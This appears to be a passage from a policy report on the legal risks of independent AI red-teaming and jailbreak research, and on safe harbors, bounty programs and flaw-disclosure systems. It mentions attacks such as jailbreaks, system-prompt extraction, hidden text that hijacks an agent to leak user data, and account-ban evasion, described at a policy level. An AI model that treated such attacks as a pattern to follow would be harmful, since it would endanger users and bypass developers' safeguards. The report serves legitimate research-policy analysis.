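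Developers have a sensible reason for the bans. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with fraud in 50 different ways could be a researcher or a fraudster, and the prompts may look identical. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, fraudsters would make the same claim.

The ban also limits how well she can test. To measure how much effort an attacker needs, she has to keep trying after the chatbot refuses. A company that suspends accounts after repeated attempts will cut off a persistent researcher sooner than a careless one. Deng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested jailbreaks on popular chatbots for *Masterkey* (2024). They left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main study, partly because it suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts and partly because it worked best in Chinese, and managed only a small experiment on it. The U.S. Copyright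 Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the fullest official review of these problems, accepts the episode as some evidence that account rules and usage limits hold back research.

The artist Reid Southen received the best-known bans while investigating whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus described the work in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). After Southen reported his first results, Midjourney banned him twice and added a term under which people who try to violate intellectual property rights face "penalties including legal action or a permanent ban from the Service". Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

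Southen's case is useful evidence because the bans followed publication. A company will notice an article about a few hundred odd prompts, even though it may have missed the prompts themselves among millions of others. Tim Boucher, who researches online trust and safety, also told the Copyright Office in 2024 that a service had banned him for this type of work.

For a single study, an account ban is usually an inconvenience. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) puts the cost of suspensions without refunds at hundreds of dollars, and adds that companies also block a banned user's credit card and email address. The Copyright Office objected that the paper cites no source for these claims and does not compare the cost with a normal research budget. The objection is fair, but a researcher who uses the same account for her other work could lose access to that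 work too, perhaps with no way to appeal.

Companies can also hinder a study without banning researchers. Academics told the Copyright Office that developers sometimes change a model without notice during a test, or stop providing logits, the numerical scores a model uses to choose each word. Legal protections for researchers would not solve either problem.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or "exceed" the access they have. Some courts used to read the law to cover anyone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose. Under that reading, a researcher who broke a chatbot's terms of service might have committed a federal crime.

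The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

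The risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) appears low for a researcher who runs an ordinary test by typing text into a chatbot through a valid account, because she is allowed to access the chatbot even if the developer forbids her purpose. Some risk remains because the Supreme Court left open whether a contract or company policy can make access unauthorized, or only a technical barrier can.

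The legal risk rises if the developer bans a researcher and she comes back. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. A federal appeals court held that breaking the terms of use did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing after Facebook had clearly withdrawn permission did. The case is older than *Van Buren* and concerned a business, but a researcher who opens a new account under another email address after a ban is in a similar position. Finishing a study through new accounts, as Southen did, may therefore carry more legal risk than starting it.

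She would also face much greater legal risk if a test gave her access to other customers' conversations or the developer's internal systems, which are off limits under any interpretation of the law.

A basic CFAA offense can bring up to a year in prison, and more serious ones carry longer terms. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge a careful academic, partly because the Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not charging good-faith security research. A test for racial bias may not count as security research, however. A company can also sue, though it must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating what happened.

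### Section 1201 and the 2024 request

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Copyright also protects software, so researchers worried that a developer might describe a chatbot's safeguards as an access control and a jailbreak as circumvention.

A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of 5,000 test prompts as a separate act, the minimum would be $1 million.

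Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes Jonathan Weiss's petition, in the proceeding that ended in 2024, for another exemption to let researchers study bias in generative AI models.

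Several groups supported Weiss, including the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research; HackerOne, which connects businesses with security testers; and a group of academics. They asked for a broader exemption that would cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among the supporters who appeared at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) that April. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters about the value of such research.

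The opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. They said the request was far too broad because televisions and disc players now also contain AI. They also argued that supporters had misidentified the obstacle. A lawyer for the copyright owners said that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

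The Register largely agreed with that last argument and recommended denying the exemption. The Librarian accepted the recommendation in full in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The U.S. Copyright Office did not doubt that the research was valuable, and it thought any copying involved was probably fair use, which copyright law permits. The request failed because its supporters had not shown that section 1201 was stopping them. The Office found that the obstacle was the developers' control of their own services, which lets them close an account even if copyright law allows the research.

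The Office also doubted that the researchers' methods violated section 1201. It considered three barriers that researchers face. On accounts, it agreed that a password system is a real access control, so hacking past one could be illegal. But someone who logs in with a valid password has not bypassed the system, even if she opened the account after a ban or intends to break the service's terms. Most federal district courts that have considered this question agree.

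Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. Researchers often program their software to wait longer after each rejected request. The Office considered this closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it. Some researchers also spread requests across several internet addresses. The Office had little evidence about this, but doubted that it counted as circumvention either.

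The safeguards include filters, hidden instructions to the model, and training that makes it refuse. Under section 1201, an access control has to require something like a key or a password before it grants access. A chatbot's safeguards don't, because an almost endless variety of prompts will pass through them. The Office also found no sign that a service processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. On this view, a jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but it does not circumvent an access control.

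The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that takes part in these proceedings, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. Some developers train a model not to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation. The NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract those instructions would be circumvention, and it supported an exemption. A court could agree with the NTIA that this is circumvention.

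The wording of the exemption was also a problem. Supporters proposed to cover tests run on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator, but a researcher with permission hardly needs an exemption, and the dispute was about tests that developers forbid. The NTIA wanted to drop the condition. The Copyright Office replied that this would be a dramatic expansion, because earlier exemptions covered devices and works that people had lawfully obtained, while a chatbot runs on someone else's servers. Heavy testing also uses the developer's computing power, which could affect its ability to offer a free service.

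In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, two supporters of the exemption request welcomed the Office's reasoning for denying it. A researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Office's analysis that common methods do not violate it. The Office also suggested that an exemption could have backfired by implying that similar research outside its limits was illegal.

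The analysis gives less protection than an exemption would. It covers only the methods in the 2024 record, and breaking encryption to study an AI product for bias probably remains illegal. The Office also declined to say that the existing exemption for security research covers trustworthiness research. Section 1201 now looks like a small risk for our researcher, who uses only prompts and a valid account.

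The Office has since begun its next proceeding, for which petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026. In October, it grouped the petitions into ten classes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) does not list the subjects of all ten, so it does not show whether AI research is among them. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027.

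Research on AI trustworthiness has no copyright exemption to renew. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes the exemption for security research, which the Register intends to keep, but none for AI trustworthiness research. If nobody petitioned for a new exemption by August, the next regular opportunity will come in about three years.

### Storing outputs

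Most chatbot output is legal to keep, including rude, biased or false answers. Sexual images of children are the main exception and carry the most serious penalties of any risk in this section.

US federal law makes it a crime to possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of a real child. A first offense can bring ten years in prison. The law has no general exception for research, and a university ethics board can't waive it. A person who had fewer than three images, and who promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, has a defense. That might help a researcher who produced an image by accident, but not someone who set out to measure how often a model produces them.

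The Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child abuse material as an example of what researchers might test for. The exemption it sought would have covered only copyright law, so a researcher whose test produced such material would still have committed a crime by keeping it. Outsiders therefore have no straightforward way to check a developer's claim that its image generator blocks this material.

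British law lets a person accused of possessing an indecent image of a child argue that they had a legitimate reason, but that defense does not cover making one. Generating an image counts as making it, so researchers whose tests produce such an image cannot use the defense. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception for testers it authorizes.

Britain also makes it an offense, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, to hold information likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. This could cover a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon. Parliament has specified that academic research can be a reasonable excuse, so our researcher has a good defense. Someone who tests models as a hobby would find it harder to show a reasonable excuse.

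### Publishing and breach of contract

A developer that objects to a paper could sue its author for breaking the terms of service. This claim avoids most of the difficulties of suing under the CFAA or section 1201, because the company does not have to prove hacking or circumvention. The company has to show that the researcher agreed to the terms and broke them, and usually that it suffered a loss.

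LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied data from public LinkedIn profiles, shows that a contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim may fail. In 2022 a federal appeals court thought hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. But hiQ had built a business on the data, whereas a researcher who sends a few thousand prompts costs a developer very little money.

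The greater harm to the developer would come from bad publicity, and courts are reluctant to award damages for that. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on its platform. X claimed that the group had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and sought compensation for lost advertising. In March 2024, a federal judge found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech and dismissed the case, but X appealed.

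The nonprofit won at that stage after eight months of litigation. A large research group can survive such a case, but a doctoral student might withdraw a paper after the first legal letter. A contract claim is the most plausible kind of lawsuit over an ordinary safeguard test, though the developer would struggle to win much money and could draw more attention to the findings.

### Hacking laws in Britain and the EU

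The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense, punishable by up to two years in prison, to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. As passed, the Act has no defense for good-faith research. Its test for authorization includes whether the person in charge of the computer consented to access "of the kind in question", so a British court might give a developer's terms more weight than an American court would after *Van Buren*. A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms has somewhat more reason to worry in London than in Boston, even if prosecution is unlikely in both places.

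A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally access a computer system without the right to do so by getting past a security measure, unless the case is minor. A chatbot user with a valid login can reasonably argue that she did not get past any security measure. But national laws differ, so a team with members in several countries may need legal advice for each country.

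### How much research do these risks prevent?

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in 2024 and concluded that terms of service often prohibit independent testing, and that companies can enforce this by suspending accounts. The review is good evidence of what companies could do to researchers at that time, but it does not measure how many researchers gave up testing.

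The U.S. Copyright Office found little evidence that section 1201 deterred research. Supporters described "chilling effects" but did not identify any project that researchers had dropped because of the law. The record also contained several studies in which researchers jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard with no reported trouble. The NTIA was more willing to believe academics who said the law discouraged them.

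The completed studies show that testing was possible, but not how much testing never happened. If ten teams consider a project and four decide against it, readers see only six papers. Still, supporters of the exemption had a strong reason to find a team that had decided against a project and to describe that project, even anonymously. Their failure to do so suggests that section 1201 itself deterred few people. It is much weaker evidence about whether terms of service deterred people, because the Office was not asking about those.

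The documented legal threats are also fairly mild. Midjourney's new term mentioned legal action in general, and there was no evidence that the company threatened Southen with a claim under section 1201. In February 2024, OpenAI argued in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain evidence for the case. The Copyright Office considered the accusation vague. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project, in its litigation with Elon Musk. The subpoenas could discourage critics, but they did not concern model testing.

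There is no well-known case of a developer suing an AI safety researcher for testing a model's safeguards. Participants in the 2024 proceeding cited none, though they would have gained from doing so. The record of that proceeding is now two years old, and it would not include a warning letter that a researcher obeyed and never mentioned. A survey could find such letters by asking researchers which models they had planned to test, whether they went ahead, and what stopped them if they did not.

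The rules' effect on research is clearest in which models researchers choose to test. Longpre and colleagues found that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, because people could run these on their own computers without risking an account. A researcher who fears suspension may test one of those models instead of the closed chatbot she wanted to examine. Her paper will still be independent safety research, but it will reveal little about the chatbot's safeguards.

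## What would a safe harbor for researchers protect, and how well do existing ones work?

A safe harbor should let researchers test the closed chatbots that most people use without risking a lawsuit or a lost account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for it, or at least to offer a fair appeal. The paper's 23 authors include Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney closed. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

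### The two commitments and what researchers owe in return

Under the legal commitment, the developer would treat the university researcher's tests of its new chatbot's safeguards as authorized under the CFAA, make no copyright claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the tests. If someone else sued her, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

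Under the technical commitment, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize her account, even if her findings might embarrass the company. If it suspended her anyway, she could appeal through a transparent process and get the account back.

In return, she would have to:

- test only the systems that the developer has put in scope
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
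- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users
- stop if she comes across other people's data, report it and delete her copies

The proposal differs from existing computer security rules mainly in that it covers any output the developer's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or false medical claims, as well as security holes.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues consider it most important that the developer not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, a company could respond to an embarrassing paper by deciding that the researcher had broken the rules and withdrawing the protection.

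Neither commitment works well alone. A developer that made only the legal commitment could still end a researcher's study by closing her account. The same ban would hinder attackers less, because they are more willing to open new accounts under false names. If the developer made only the technical commitment, it could still threaten her with legal action after she finished the study.

Even together, the two promises bind only the developer, which cannot waive criminal law. But a hacking charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorized, so a public statement authorizing a researcher's tests would make such a charge much harder to bring. The statement would not help her if a test produced child sexual abuse images.

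### Approval in advance or appeal afterward

A developer could carry out the technical commitment by approving researchers in advance. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits decide who gets access, to keep the developer from choosing only friendly researchers. Each organization would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse back to it. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

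The alternative is to let anyone test and let suspended researchers appeal. This would suit people without an institution behind them, such as Southen, but the model under study could be gone before a slow appeal is decided. The appeals process also has to work in practice. The 2024 review found evidence of one at only three of seven companies, and one of those three was Midjourney, which suspended Southen without warning or explanation.

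A developer could offer both, with advance approval for the most dangerous tests and appeals for the rest.

### Five forms of protection

Prosecutors and legislators, as well as developers, can offer researchers a safe harbor. Their protections differ in whom they bind and which flaws they cover.

| Form | Example | Whom it binds | What it covers | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | Anthropic's disclosure policy | Anthropic | Technical security flaws | Tests of the models themselves; claims by third parties |
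| Shared template | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Companies that adopt it | Security and safety flaws in their own AI systems | Other companies' systems; claims by third parties, though adopters promise support |
| Prosecutors' policy | US Justice Department, 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Mainly security flaws | Civil lawsuits, state charges and account bans |
| Statutory defense | Belgium's rules on ethical hacking | Belgian prosecutors and courts | Security flaws | Account bans, foreign law, and tests for bias or harmful answers |
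| Right of access | EU Digital Services Act | The largest online platforms and search engines | Data for studying large-scale risks | Most chatbots, and jailbreak tests |

### What leading labs promise

Company promises can be narrow. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into technical flaws in its websites and computer systems. The promise excludes red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, and problems with the models' answers. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, so our researcher could report one, but the promise would not cover the tests that found it.

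Anthropic also reserves the "sole determination" of whether someone acted in good faith, which the 2024 proposal warned against. Researchers may not disclose a flaw until the company gives them written notice. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline after which researchers could publish without that notice. The company has a separate bounty program for model safety, which it expanded in 2024.

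OpenAI has promised more. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Its bounty terms from that period promised safe harbor for research on model issues if the research followed its policy, though it seldom paid for such findings.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws in March. It pays, for example, for attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for ways to evade account bans. Outside the program, evading a ban could expose a researcher to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The program doesn't pay for ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

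A flaw that earns no reward may still fall under a safe harbor, because payment and legal protection are separate. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's new bounty follows the rules of its security bounty, with several additions, so the security bounty's safe harbor may still cover jailbreak research. A researcher would be wise to get written confirmation of this before starting.

OpenAI runs its most sensitive testing privately. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of biosafety questions. The privacy makes sense because a successful entry is a method for getting dangerous biological help. But OpenAI decides who takes part. It also chooses the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good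 faith’ AI research*.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) concluded that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. The brief draws on the 2024 review and shares several of its authors, so the two are not independent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current terms suggest that large gaps remain.

### HackerOne's template

With a standard safe harbor text, companies don't have to write their own promises and researchers don't have to interpret a different one for each company. The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched such a text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them over authorized work.

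The template covers attempts to bypass a model's safety rules and produce unintended outputs, which Anthropic's policy leaves out. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established practice in security research. That practice may not help much in disputes about AI, where researchers have few agreed norms on questions such as how many dangerous answers a tester may collect.

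The template has two significant gaps. Adopting it does not change which systems a program covers, so a company could display the badge while leaving its main chatbot out of scope. The commitments HackerOne describes also don't include keeping researchers' accounts open, so the template mostly provides the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement names prominent customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense, but does not identify any of them as adopters. HackerOne includes its older safe harbor for traditional security research in new programs by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found even the older one in only 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent. The auditor did not publish the underlying data, so that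 count is hard to check, but adoption of the newer, optional AI version is probably lower. Adopters display a badge on their program pages, so HackerOne could easily publish a list.

### Prosecutors and legislators

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

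Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval.

Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". But the department said that violating a restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. That gives some protection to a bias researcher with a valid account, even if her work doesn't count as security research.

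The policy does not affect civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. It also does not bind state prosecutors, and the department can replace it, as it did with its 2014 policy.

A statute would be harder to withdraw than a company's promise. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission, if they do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and don't publish without the center's agreement. However, the law was written for flaws in computer systems, and a chatbot's biased answers may not count as such a flaw.

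In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked the US Congress to add AI to a proposed safe harbor for social media research. Several companies had told them they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. If that is still true, voluntary templates will mostly attract companies that were already willing to accept outside testing.

### Access to data in the EU

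The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data they need, as well as protection from punishment. The right to data covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated for having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for these companies' internal data to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or children. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

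The regulator decides whether researchers qualify, so a platform cannot reject them merely for criticizing it. The platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to use this process since October 2025. The Act separately requires platforms to let qualified researchers study publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting such data independently.

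The Act applies directly to few AI models. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. Data access under the Act might help our researcher learn how often a search engine's AI gives users false information about an election, but it would not entitle them to jailbreak the model.

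### State bills and AI-assisted research

State legislators have written many AI bills without protecting researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states in August, including four that had become law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. It looked at people who use a frontier model to find weaknesses in other computer systems with the owners' permission, a different group from our researcher. None of the ten bills has a safe harbor for them, though none punishes or regulates them either.

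Disclose.io expects the bills to affect these researchers indirectly. Large developers must plan for the risk that their models assist a catastrophic cyberattack. When someone asks a model to look for holes in a hospital's network, the developer often can't tell whether the hospital agreed. This requirement gives the developer one more reason to refuse. Disclose.io presents this as an inference. The added effect may be small, because developers already refused many such requests before legislators drafted the bills.

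Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution. It counts access to a computer as a cyberattack only if the access is unauthorized, so a test the hospital has approved is not a cyberattack under the law. A developer can still block the request, because the law does not require it to treat authorized testers differently.

### Claims by third parties

The largest remaining gap in company promises is that they do not cover third parties' terms. During a test, an AI agent may visit other companies' websites, use their software or handle their customers' data. The developer can forgive a breach of its own terms but not a breach of those companies' terms. OpenAI tells researchers who test connections between its agents and outside tools to comply with the third parties' terms.

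GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reduces this risk when a reported flaw affects another company. It may pass on the technical details, but only after telling the researcher and getting the other company's commitment not to sue. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. This approach would work well when a reported flaw affects a supplier, but it would not help if a test had already damaged the supplier's systems and the supplier found out by itself.

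HackerOne's promise of support could also help, depending on what the support includes. Paying for a lawyer would help a doctoral student much more than a letter confirming that a test was authorized, which costs the company almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues add that safe harbors should not create a liability gap. A careless tester who deletes a stranger's files should still have to pay for the damage.

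### After a researcher finds a flaw

Suppose our researcher discovers that a string of odd characters makes the chatbot ignore its safeguards, and suspects that it also works on two rival chatbots. The security field has practiced coordinated disclosure for about 30 years: the finder tells the maker first and allows time for a fix before publishing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed extending this practice from security holes to flaws in AI models generally.

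According to another paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), this would require standard flaw reports with rules for researchers, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a way to send each report to everyone affected. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI safe harbor follows.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from 7 questions (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI). Many AI researchers did not know some of these systems existed. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' systems could have the same flaw.

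Our researcher would therefore probably have to fill in three different forms. Anthropic explicitly asks people to send a separate report to each affected organization. If she reports to only one company, the other two chatbots may stay vulnerable.

FLARE-AI is also the name of a free reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built to solve this problem. It works in four main steps:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
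2. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the normal process and directs her to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.
3. Otherwise, it shows only the questions relevant to her case. Six are required, and a full report can have up to 30. Developers especially want the model's version and how she reached it, such as through an app or another company's product.
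4. She downloads the report or sends it to the developers, security agencies and incident databases that she selects.

Because the reports all have the same format, recipients can process them automatically. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar subscription system, in which Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its Llama models.

Good coordination can reduce a researcher's legal risk as well as her paperwork. To confirm that her string works on the rival chatbots, she would have to test them herself, which might breach two more contracts. If a coordinator sends her report to the rival companies, they can test their own models.

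The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The tool does not file legally required incident reports with regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

### Objections to protecting researchers

Fraudsters could claim to be researchers. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several people who wrote the proposal reply that protection depends on a later judgment of what the person did. Someone who used a jailbreak to write scam emails, reported nothing and kept the method would fail every test of good faith. This answer is convincing for the legal commitment, because a court has time to examine the evidence.

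It is less convincing for the technical commitment. A developer that sees a stream of requests for malware has to decide quickly whether to close the account, before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Advance approval solves much of this problem, since the developer would recognize the account. But someone could steal an approved account, or a dishonest team member could misuse it, so Klyman and colleagues go too far in saying that safety testing brings no additional safety risks. A developer can reduce these risks by continuing to monitor approved accounts and keeping its strictest filters on for the few subjects, such as biological weapons, where one leaked answer could do great harm.

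Criminals could also exploit published flaws. Klyman and colleagues answer that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that secrecy only keeps the public from knowing about them. This is probably true of simple jailbreaks that thousands of people could stumble on, but less certain for an attack that took a skilled team weeks to develop.

The usual 90 days of confidentiality may also suit AI less well than ordinary software. A company can typically fix a software bug with an update, but a developer may have no complete fix for a jailbreak, and nobody can recall open-weight models that share the weakness. Researchers can often publish how frequently an attack succeeds and which models it affects while withholding the exact prompts. This makes the result harder for other scientists to check, so a trusted body could hold the prompts and give them to qualified people.

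Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their tool removes one target by not keeping reports centrally, but every recipient still holds a copy.

Vetting may exclude critics. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improves the chance of getting into its programs, and that some applicants hear nothing back. This impression comes from informal conversations among people who already do such research, so it does not show how common favoritism is. Outside reviewers would help, but not if the company picks only a few friendly universities to do the reviewing. The EU's approach protects better against favoritism because a public official applies published criteria. An unaffiliated artist like Southen would still have trouble qualifying for internal data, so any vetted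 program needs an appeals route for people who do not qualify.

### Do safe harbors bring in more useful reports?

The best evidence on how well safe harbors work comes from computer security, and is suggestive but not conclusive. In November 2016, the US Defense Department opened its first general legal channel for outsiders to report flaws and promised not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. By March 2024 it had processed more than 50,000 reports. Outsiders clearly had a great deal to report, but because the department introduced the channel and the promise together, the total does not show how much the promise contributed.

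In a 2016 survey by a working group that the NTIA convened, 60 percent of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet about 92 percent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Fear of legal action may therefore affect which companies researchers approach more than whether they report at all.

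Researchers who lack legal protection may abandon their work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social media platform X for fear of a lawsuit. X had also made its data much more expensive that year, which would have ended some projects even without a legal threat.

HackerOne could produce better evidence because companies will adopt its AI safe harbor at different times. It could compare how reports change at each company after adoption with how they change over the same period at similar companies that have not adopted it. It would have to account for changes in rewards and scope, which a company may make when it adds a safe harbor. It should also count the flaws that companies confirmed and fixed, since a rise in reports of minor flaws, such as a chatbot using rude language, could hide a fall in reports of serious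 ones.

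## Which laws get in the way of requiring companies to test and report?

A developer that dislikes outside scrutiny can refuse to offer a safe harbor, but if a law orders it to test its models and report the results, it has to comply or challenge the law in court. Most of the legal objections it could raise concern who may see the evidence, so a challenge is more likely to limit publication than testing.

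| Obstacle | What it threatens most | Upheld or only asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Published predictions and opinions about risk | Courts have blocked similar duties in other fields; a judge declined to block an AI law in March 2026 |
| Trade secrets | Published technical details | Courts have upheld it in some cases |
| Use of reports in lawsuits | Frank incident reports | A practical fear, not a legal bar |
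| Antitrust | Sharing findings with competitors | Asserted by companies |
| Privacy | Handing over users' conversations | Courts accept the concern, but have still ordered disclosure |
| Classification | Publishing government test results | Well established |
| Federal preemption | All state duties | Congress has the power but has not overridden the state frontier AI laws |

### Free speech

When the US government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might use.

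The most lenient test, from the 1985 *Zauderer* case, allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial government interest and do not unduly burden the company. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the law must also directly advance that interest and demand no more than necessary. Both tests apply only to commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling something. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to other compelled speech, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and few laws survive it.

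The choice of test often decides the case, and courts have become less willing to use the lenient one. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Courts have since struck down required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, as experts also do about catastrophic AI risk.

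In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made online services report on risks to children. It applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions about which content was harmful. The reports would have gone to the state in confidence, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied. Requiring companies to send risk assessments to Cal OES instead of publishing them may therefore still raise First Amendment problems.

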